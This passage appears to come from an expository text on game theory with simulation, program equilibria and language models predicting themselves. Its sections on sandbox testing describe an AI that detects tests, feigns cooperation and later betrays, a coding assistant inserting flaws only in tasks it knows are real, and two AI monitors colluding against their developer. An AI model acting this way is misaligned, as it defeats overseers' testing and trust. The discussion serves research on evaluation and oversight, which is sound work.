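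Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, found that ordinary Nash equilibrium also strongly restricts automata when players want to keep them simple. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, show that these restrictions do not always hold. If using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players can use mixed automata, which introduce randomness, the full range of payoffs from the usual folk theorem is possible again, including full cooperation.

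Neyman's limits on memory lead to cooperation in a different way. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, some equilibrium gives both players within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With k = 2 and a million rounds, that range runs from a thousand states to a trillion. Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, stresses that the limits are "possibly very large".

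This is surprising, since an automaton with a million states can count a million rounds. But the equilibrium strategies also require the players to remember a short history of random moves, which uses up the states they would need for counting. If the number of states grows exponentially in T at a fast enough rate, the limit on states has no effect and the players defect throughout. Halpern and Pass doubt that such elaborate strategies explain why ordinary people cooperate, and tit-for-tat does seem more believable.

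### Known costs and isolated programs

Like the single-agent model, a machine game assumes that players know how much computation each program uses and can pick the best one without doing any computation to choose. Halpern and Pass propose giving each player a small set of familiar programs, including one for "thinking", which can find new programs or improve the estimates for old ones. The player could stop thinking and act at any time. Their 2019 paper also considers players who may change programs partway through a computation, for instance because they have already learned enough.

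The basic model also runs each program in isolation. A program's inputs are its player's private information, some coin tosses and, in a repeated game, the earlier moves. They don't include the other player's program or a forecast of what that program will do.

The definition of equilibrium nevertheless gives the players themselves such a forecast, because each player's program has to be a best reply to the one the other player actually chose. In rock-paper-scissors, you can reply to a program that always plays rock with one that always plays paper, and your payoff is reduced only by the usual 1, with no deduction for finding out what the other program would do. If your program had to find this out during the game, it would need access to the other program, and running it would reduce your payoff further. Each player might then want to wait for the other's move before choosing.

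## Paying to simulate another player before trusting it

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one of two players can pay a fixed fee to run the other's program and learn exactly what the other will do before choosing. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, which always makes a forecast, this player must first decide whether a forecast is worth the fee.

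Player 1, the simulator, gets one extra action, "simulate". If player 2 has chosen action b and the fee is c, simulating pays player 1

max u₁(a, b) − c

where the maximum is taken over player 1's ordinary actions a. In other words, player 1 makes the best reply to b and pays the fee. Player 2 gets whatever that reply gives it. Unlike the time-limited predictor in Newcomb's problem, the simulator can always run the program to the end.

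### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. To win her over, Bobble shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and see what it does.

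The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | The AI cooperates | The AI betrays her |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

After simulating, Alice trusts the AI if it cooperated in the sandbox and walks away if it didn't.

Without the option in the bottom row, Alice won't make a deal. If the AI betrays her with probability d, trusting it is worth 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d to her, so she should trust it only if d is below 20%. But if there is any chance that she will trust it, Bobble earns more by betraying her.

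Simulation adds an equilibrium in which they usually do business. Both players have to randomize in it. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. Alice would then save the fee by trusting the AI blindly, and Bobble would start betraying her. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent between two actions:

1. Trusting is worth 25 − 125d to Alice, and simulating is worth 25(1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d. These are equal when 100d = 7, so the AI betrays her with probability 7/100.
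2. Cooperating pays Bobble 25 whether Alice simulates or trusts. If she simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly, betrayal pays 150(1 − s). These are equal when 1 − s = 25/150, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6.
3. Alice's average payoff is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and Bobble's is 25.

Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. But in about one of every 86 deals, Alice trusts blindly, the AI betrays her, and she loses her savings.

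### What the fee changes

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulating as the amount Alice would gain, before paying the fee, from knowing the AI's action:

VoI = Σ Pr(b) · max u₁(a, b) − max Σ Pr(b) · u₁(a, b)

The investor made the same calculation when she considered paying to learn a stock's value, except that the stock's chances didn't depend on whether she looked. In the trust game, the information is worth 100d if d is at most 20%, and 25(1 − d) if d is higher. Alice would always simulate if the information were worth more than the fee, and never if it were worth less. She can mix simulating with another action only if the information is worth exactly the fee.

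If the fee fell from $7,000 to $1,000, Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that probability depends on Bobble's payoffs of $25,000 and $150,000, which don't include the fee. The betrayal rate would fall instead, from 7% to 1%. Alice would save an average of $5,000 in fees, but her payoff would rise by $7,500, to $23,750, because Bobble would also betray her less often. Bobble would still get $25,000.

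Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the fee changes, the simulator's equilibrium strategy stays constant and the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of breakpoints where the equilibrium can jump.

In the trust game, simulating Bobble, the AI, is never worth more than 20 to Alice, so at a higher fee she doesn't simulate and there is no deal. At a fee of zero, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble never betrays her and she simulates at least five sixths of the time. If someone pays Alice to simulate, she always does, and Bobble always cooperates, as if it had to announce its move first. A fee of zero or less may be unrealistic, though. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone paid to check an AI will be tempted to check it carelessly and keep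 the money.

The equilibrium with no deal also remains unless the fee is negative. At a fee of 7, the AI must betray at least 72% of the time in this equilibrium, so that simulating isn't worthwhile. Economists had already found a similar problem in games where one player can pay to see another's commitment. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, showed that even a tiny fee makes the commitment worthless in every equilibrium without randomization. The trust game fits this pattern, since its only equilibrium without randomization is the one with no deal. Morgan and Vardy (2013) extended the 2004 result to many standard market games, but found that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.

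### Who gains from simulation

Kovařík and colleagues define a generalized trust game as one in which letting player 2 publicly commit to an action would leave both players better off than in any of the game's equilibria. They prove that, given a technical condition about ties, allowing simulation always adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any of the original ones, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

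In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who can simulate the opponent for less than the value of a win can pay the fee and win every round.

The simulator can also lose from being able to simulate. In this game, the simulator chooses the row and receives the first payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
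| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the simulator always simulates, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the simulator will reply with Up. The column player then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1. This outcome is a second equilibrium if simulating is free, and the only equilibrium if someone pays the simulator to simulate.

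Simulation can even harm both players. Suppose two people can start a business that earns them 100 each. The second puts their profits in an account with a four-letter password, which the first could try to guess. A correct guess would raise the first person's payoff to 200, but a wrong one would mean jail, and there are 456,976 possible passwords. Without simulation, they start the business and the first person doesn't guess. With cheap simulation, the first person would learn the password and take the money. The second expects this and refuses to take part, so both get nothing.

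Sometimes a moderate fee is best. Suppose Alice can play with Bob or walk away, and Bob can choose either the joint business or a rigged guessing game that almost always wins him 150 from her. If simulation is free, Bob won't play, because she would steal his profits. If it is too expensive, Alice won't play, because he would choose the guessing game. At a fee of 101, it costs slightly too much to be worth using just to steal the 100, but it would save her 300 in the guessing game. In the resulting equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time, Bob chooses the guessing game about once in 200 times, and they average about 99 and 75. (Kovařík and colleagues put Bob's rate at one in 400, but Alice would then have no reason to simulate.)

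They also prove that there is probably no fast general method for telling whether simulation would benefit both players. The problem is much easier if the fee is low and no two payoffs are equal, because the time needed to find every equilibrium then grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table.

### An AI that tosses its own coins

In these games, simulation reveals the AI's exact move even if the AI randomizes. That is unrealistic if the AI has a source of randomness that the simulator can't predict. In the 2024 model by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice learns only the probability of each move. If Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors for him and it chooses each move a third of the time, she learns nothing useful by simulating it.

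Their trust game has slightly different payoffs, again in thousands of dollars. Cooperation gives Alice and Bob 20 each, betrayal costs her 100 and gives him 100, and simulation costs 2. Bob can do better than sending a robot that always cooperates by sending one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice will still trust it after simulating it. At 85%, trusting the robot earns her just enough to recover the fee. But she has already spent the fee when she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob can lower the rate to just above 83.3% (100/120). Trusting the robot then earns her almost nothing, so she would have done better not to simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk away.

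Randomization protects Bob from simulation here, but he loses the deal as a result. Alice could solve the problem if she could commit to rejecting any robot that cooperates less than, say, 95% of the time. She can't do this in the model, because the simulator always makes the best reply to what she learns.

Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can register the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Cooperation then gives each of them $10,000, while betrayal costs her only $25,000 and gives Bob $25,000. If the robot cooperates less than about 88.2% of the time, she prefers partial trust to full trust. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has the robot cooperate just often enough to get it. With a simulation fee of $2,000, in equilibrium he sends this robot 92% of the time and one that always betrays her 8% of the time. Alice simulates 31%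 of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She gains about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200.

For this to work, the robot must not be able to tell how far Alice trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, learning only the probabilities can't help both players. But it can be better than learning the exact move. In the password game, a randomly generated password would stay secret, so the two people could start their business.

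### Can the AI tell that it is in a sandbox?

The 2023 model by Kovařík and colleagues assumes that the AI either can't tell it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. The trust game can tolerate only a small failure of this assumption. Suppose a treacherous AI recognizes the sandbox with probability t and then pretends to cooperate. Even if Alice always simulates, betrayal earns Bobble an average of 150t, which is more than the 25 from cooperating if t is above 1/6. In that case, Alice should walk away. If t is 10%, the equilibrium survives, but the AI betrays her 7.8% of the time and she has to simulate 93% of the time. Bobble could also cheat by giving her fake source code or changing the program after she tests it.

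In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) argue that a perfect simulation of an AI's situation is possible in principle. A program learns about the world only through a stream of bits, and a simulation can supply the same bits. In practice, the difficulty depends on how much of the world the simulation has to imitate. Suppose two donors each write a program that decides how much a trusted third party should give to charity on their behalf. If the programs receive only a list of numbers and output an amount, they can't distinguish a simulation from a real run. If they need access to the donors' online bank accounts, the third party has to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. Alice's programmer would have a similar problem with an AI that manages her savings.

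AI developers face the same difficulty when they test whether a system is safe. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant that may want to put security flaws in its code. The developer gives it 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. An assistant that inserted flaws in 1% of tasks, whether or not it might be caught, would have less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of passing. One that acts strategically but can't tell tests from real tasks does best to insert a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. This gives it a 37% chance of passing, after which it inserts about ten flaws in real use. The tests therefore often catch the strategic assistant, and they limit the harm it does when it passes.

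If the assistant can always recognize a test, the tests reveal nothing about how it will behave afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. The tests can also fail if the assistant can tell that just a few real tasks are real. With these numbers, if more than about one real task in 1,000 is unmistakably real and no test is recognizable, the assistant's best strategy is to insert flaws only in those tasks. It then passes every test, and adding more tests only gives it more reason to wait for a task it knows is real.

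*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) develops algorithms for problems in which an agent can't remember what it has already done. An AI that can't tell tests from real use is in this position, because it doesn't know whether it has already passed the tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that it affects the models' behavior.

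Recognizing a test and reacting to it seem to be separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and co-authors found that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were in a test, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning.

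*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may also behave worse in a test because it realizes that its actions have no real consequences. Alice might then reject an AI that would have been honest with her money. To rely on her sandbox, she would need to know how often the AI behaves differently outside it, which she can't learn from a measure of whether the AI can recognize a sandbox.

### Simulating both players together

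An agent that can't tell whether it is in a simulation may have a reason to cooperate. In the 2024 paper by Kovarik and colleagues, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and a device shows them a simulation of their own game before they choose. A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation, because a program that has seen one can infer it is in the real game, so it defects.

The device therefore also lets the simulated programs watch a simulation first, and so on. Each time, it has a 1% chance of not starting another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. A program that has watched 40 nested simulations can't determine whether it is in the real game or in a simulation that others are watching. Only the payoffs in the real game count for it.

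Suppose both programs cooperate unless they have seen a defection. A program that defects gains only if it is in the real game, which has a probability of 1%. Otherwise, the programs watching it will defect in turn, and so will the real ones. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 2 in the real game and loses 6 in a simulation. If p is the chance that the device agrees to start another simulation, cooperation is an equilibrium when

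2(1 − p) ≤ 6p

which means that p must be at least 1/4.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is equivalent to a repeated game with no known last round. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real game to the last. The folk theorem therefore applies, which allows very unequal outcomes as well as full cooperation. But if the device can run only a known maximum number of simulations, a program that has observed that many must be in the real game, so it defects. Cooperation then unravels, as it does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

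Programs can also simulate each other separately, as in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), but they too need a random stopping rule, or each would simulate the other forever.

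## Programs that prove what other programs will do

A program can sometimes read another program's source code and prove what it will do without running it. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma use programs like this, they can cooperate even though they play only once and neither can punish the other afterwards.

In Lewis's version of the game, you cooperate by declining the $1,000 and defect by taking it. Suppose you and I each submit a program to choose for us, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither of us can gain by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined the idea in 2004, and researchers now call the study of such games *open-source game theory*. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but other equilibria leave us both better off.

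### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they aren't. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If we both submit CliqueBot, we get $1,000,000 each. If you submit anything else, my CliqueBot takes the $1,000, and you get at most $1,000.

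This equilibrium is brittle. If you add a comment to your copy, or write it in another programming language, the two programs no longer match and both defect. You could give the program a list of other programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones belong on it.

### Simulations that never end

A more flexible program would simulate the other program and copy its choice. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But suppose we both submit a program of this kind. Mine starts by simulating yours, which starts by simulating mine, and so on without end, so neither program ever makes a choice.

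A time limit ends the regress but may not produce cooperation. If each simulation has a little less time than the one that contains it, the innermost one runs out first. If the programs defect when they run out of time, the innermost one defects and all the others copy it. A random stopping rule or replacing simulation with proof can solve this problem.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

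Slepnev was the first to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each will cooperate only after proving that the other will. The programs don't have to be copies of each other. Let A be the statement "program 1 cooperates with program 2", and let B be "program 2 cooperates with program 1".

1. If A has a proof, program 2 finds it and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
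2. Suppose the combined statement "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and so does B.
3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Neither program runs the other. The spurious proof that cost an agent five dollars came from the same theorem. In both cases, a statement is true because of what a program does when it finds the proof. FairBot benefits because it acts on proofs of cooperation.

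FairBots can cooperate with each other even if they are written in different languages or search for proofs in different formal systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and gain another $1,000. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

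This second proof needs a stronger system. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to show that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove the false statement that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot's second search adds that consistency as an axiom. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

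### Making the proof fit

These programs can search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch considers a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. It still seems that two such programs should defect, since a chain of proofs about proofs would soon exceed any limit.

Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on the limit k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than the logarithm of k, assuming the system can check its own proofs efficiently. For two FairBots, p(k) is "both cooperate" and f(k) is k itself, which grows much faster than its logarithm.

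The argument still works with a finite limit because the proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence has a short enough proof, the programs will cooperate", instead of following the chain. The proof gets longer as k increases, mainly because it has to mention k, but doubling k makes k only one binary digit longer.

Suppose the proof takes a million characters plus 1,000 for each binary digit of k, the limit on proof length. With a limit of 1,000,000 characters, the programs would need a proof of 1,020,000 characters, so both would defect. Raising the limit to 1,100,000 would lengthen the proof to only 1,021,000 characters, so both would cooperate. Critch also proves a version for programs that differ from each other, in which each program's limit is higher when its opponent's code is longer.

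Nobody has calculated the actual threshold. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the theorem for one specific formal system, but it also shows only that a threshold exists. One step uses an upper bound on the length of a proof that a given proof exists. The bound is a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the given proof. Even if that proof has only log₂k characters, the 16th power of its length stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower because the polynomial is an upper bound, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that cooperation would begin at a practical size.

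Searching for a proof can also take too long. Even if proofs used only two symbols, there would be about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 characters to try. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that programs can search proofs in any order, so two programs that both try the right proof first finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two such programs could run and cooperate on an ordinary home computer if they searched for proofs intelligently. But a program that starts with a ready-made proof is fast only against opponents that the proof fits, which brings back some of CliqueBot's brittleness.

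### Programs that seem bound to defect

Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots with limited searches would do. Around 95% expected them to defect. Other programs of this kind are just as hard to predict.

| Program | Rule | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate | Both cooperate |
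| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperates if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, the other will cooperate" | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | Defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, the other will defect" | Both defect |

Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more lenient than FairBot. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and it never defects against a program that cooperates. But a proof that two CUPODs defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. These results hold when the search limit is large enough.

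CIMCIC cooperates with its own copy because it only has to prove the trivial statement "if this program cooperates, this program cooperates". This makes the result less surprising than Critch and colleagues suggest. FairBot against CIMCIC is a better test. FairBot won't cooperate until it has proved that CIMCIC will, and CIMCIC won't cooperate until it has proved that FairBot would reciprocate.

1. Suppose P has a proof of at most k/2 characters, where k is the search limit.
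2. A few more lines turn it into a proof that CIMCIC cooperates. This still fits within the limit, so FairBot finds it and cooperates.
3. A few different lines turn it into a proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates, FairBot cooperates", since an if-then statement is true whenever its second half is true. CIMCIC finds this proof and cooperates.
4. So if P has a proof of at most k/2 characters, P is true, and the system can prove this.
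5. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, P has a proof once k is large enough, and both programs cooperate.

Critch and colleagues think the same logic could apply to companies and governments that open their rules to each other. If two institutions are each willing to cooperate once they know the other will, they could start as soon as they had inspected each other's rules. But inspection might lead two institutions to defect if they had been cooperating only because neither could tell what the other would do. The analogy is suggestive, though unlike a program, people in an institution can ignore its rules.

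### Checking the theory by computer

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalized the theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalization is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but readers don't have to trust the models, because Lean checks the proofs.

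Duclaux and colleagues settle a question that Critch and colleagues had left open: what happens when FairBot plays CUPOD. In their formal system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof always gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot's code into CUPOD's, so the two programs must make opposite choices against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the search limit. With Lewis's payoffs, FairBot's owner gets $1,001,000 and CUPOD's owner gets nothing.

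They also found that, with a large enough search limit, DIMCID defects against every program. Critch and colleagues had mistakenly written that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, the other will defect" also has a proof, because the first proof rules out its condition. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore does defect. This is a spurious proof like the one about the ten-dollar bill, and it lowers DIMCID's payoff against FairBot, because both programs then defect.

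Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings among 12 programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic: how long a proof must be to show that no contradiction can be proved within a given length. The problem arises when one program cooperates only because its own search for a proof has failed. To rely on that cooperation, the other program must prove that the search fails, and this proof may exceed its length limit.

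Duclaux and colleagues show that a version of PrudentBot with limited searches exists, but whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the same unsolved problem. Barasz and colleagues' results for PrudentBot may therefore not hold on real computers, at least when both of its searches have the same limit.

### When programs see only part of each other

Players rarely have each other's full source code, so Duclaux and colleagues replace it with the probabilities that the opponent is each of eight programs. A program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution level. *Transparency* is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

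In simulated populations, programs that earned more than average became more common. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. When transparency was 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The transparency threshold rose with caution, from 0.14 at a caution level of 0.5 to 0.66 at a level of 0.9, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

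The information players have about each other's programs also has to be about behavior. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomization are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. If you know only which company made my program, and that company also makes programs that defect, I can switch to one of those without your noticing. You therefore gain nothing by having your program reward mine for cooperating.

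Cooperation between programs can harm others. Suppose a developer asks two AI systems to report each other's misconduct. If each gains by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating means colluding against the developer. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should control how much such systems can learn about each other.

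That advice is sensible, but the simulations don't show that less transparency is always safer. Two pairings among the eight programs depend on the unsolved problem, and the thresholds above assume that the relevant proofs don't fit within the limit. If they do, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but the more cautious programs also cooperate fully with one another in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

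### Language models that write the programs

None of this work shows whether an AI system could read or write such programs in practice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested language models on both.

For the reading test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave a model each program's code and had it predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In some versions they removed the comments so that the models couldn't rely on them, and in the hardest version they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

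The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 87.6% of the programs correctly with their original names and 84.2% with meaningless ones, so it was mostly following the logic of the code. Weaker models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering (*chain of thought*). Mistral Small was right 40.2% of the time without it, which is worse than tossing a coin, and 79.7% of the time with it. Much stronger models released since then would probably score higher.

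All the models had more trouble with programs that choose at random, and some of this is unavoidable. A program that defects in 5% of rounds has about a 60% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so even a perfect reader would often be wrong about it. The test is easier than open-source game theory because the opponent is fixed and very simple, so the models didn't have to predict a program that was reading another program.

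In the writing test, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played each other. Each contest had ten stages, each with ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. Between stages, each model saw its opponent's last program and could rewrite its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

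The strategies reflected these instructions. According to another language model that classified them, the cooperative models mostly wrote defenses against their opponents' last programs and sometimes copied parts of those programs. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents the most, and were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead. But they didn't earn much more than their opponents. In the coin game, one deceptive model's program used a simple model of a greedy player to simulate its opponent's next move before choosing its own.

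When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a changing population, the plain payoff maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive models could take over, depending on the starting mix.

This is weak evidence that the models found program equilibria like those in the theory. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up close to tit-for-tat, which players can use without seeing any code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also didn't ask the models to prove anything about the programs, so the tests don't show whether a model could carry out FairBot's strategy.

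### From short programs to neural networks

A proof about FairBot can be short because it relies only on the fact that FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a certain proof. A neural network has no line of code that states such a rule. Its behavior depends on a huge number of weights set by training, and usually the only way to learn exactly how it will respond to an input is to run it.

A complete record of that run would prove what the network does, but only for that one input, and it would be as long as the computation. If the input included a second network examining the first in the same way, each would have to simulate the other, and the regress would return.

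Testing can't fully replace proof, because using Löb's theorem requires a proof that a network will reciprocate cooperation, even if it has done so in a million tests. Critch and colleagues relax what the program has to prove. In one version, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%. This allows some randomness in what the programs do, but each still needs a proof about the other's probabilities.

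Duclaux and colleagues accept that a wide gap separates their small programs from large language models. They expect that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, could help identify network features that other agents can reason about. Critch and colleagues suggest that formal logic may not be essential, because an agent might reach the same results if it could represent its own chains of reasoning and track how much computation they take.

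In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, a network writes a short program that plays on its behalf. An opponent can predict the choice by reading the program, without understanding the network, provided it can be sure that this program will really make the choice. But the network can replace the program before the next stage, and the opponent would have to predict the network to predict the replacement.

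## Language models forecasting their own answers

The simplest way to predict a language model's answer is to prompt the model for a forecast before it writes out its reasoning, which can run to thousands of words. Someone with access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can instead try to predict the answer from them. Both kinds of forecast take far less computation than a full chain of thought. By the break-even rule for copying a forecast, the model should skip the reasoning if the benefit of saving computation exceeds the harm from the extra mistakes.

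### Asking for the answer in advance

In 2024 Felix Binder and co-authors trained language models to predict properties of their own responses without first writing the responses out, and trained other models to predict the same properties. The models predicting themselves did better. The researchers took this as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders lack.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, trained four newer models in a similar way on 30,000 examples. On question types left out of the training, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Before training, its forecasts were barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer, which would have scored 43.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much better without training, scoring 62.2% when the most common answer would have scored 38.4%.

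A model that wants to skip its reasoning has to foresee where the reasoning would lead. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested this with 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options. They chose dilemmas on which three language models disagreed, so that there was no obvious answer to fall back on. For each dilemma, they collected three sets of probabilities from the model:

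- its average conclusion after reasoning through the dilemma ten times
- a snap judgment with no reasoning
- a forecast, also with no reasoning, of what its "future self" would conclude after thinking step by step

They measured how far the snap judgment and the forecast each were from the reasoned conclusion, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the reasoned probability of each option and q is the probability being compared with it, the divergence is

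Σ p · ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 90% after reasoning. The divergence is about 0.04 if its forecast was 80%, and about 0.37 if its snap judgment was 50%.

OpenAI's GPT 5.2's forecasts of its reasoned conclusions were much closer to those conclusions than its snap judgments were. Similarly, the woman's first instinct might be to turn the job down, even though she could correctly predict that she would accept it after an hour's thought.

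Asking for a forecast may simply have made the model judge the dilemma more carefully. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that this request spread the model's attention over more of the text. Copying this attention pattern into the snap judgment accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. They suggest that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis, much as written reasoning would. If that is right, GPT 5.2's "forecast" might just be a better quick judgment. This distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to save computation.

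Naphade and colleagues also had models predict a particular word of their next response, recognize which version of a question had produced a response, and give clues to help another copy of the model guess a word. On average across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time. This comparison did not include GPT 5.2.

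### Asking a model how it usually behaves

In their main experiment, Blandfort and Pawar had models forecast their own habits instead of single answers. They used nine evaluations of behavior such as bias, gaming the scoring of a task and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers questions in many academic subjects, and the tester pushes back when an answer is correct. The model has to forecast how often it will give up a correct answer in each subject. Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject, which was wrong and didn't show in which subjects it was most likely to give in.

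The researchers tested nine models from six companies, including three of the models with and without reasoning. The table shows how well different forecasts tracked the measured behavior. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the behavior, and 0 means they were no help in predicting it.

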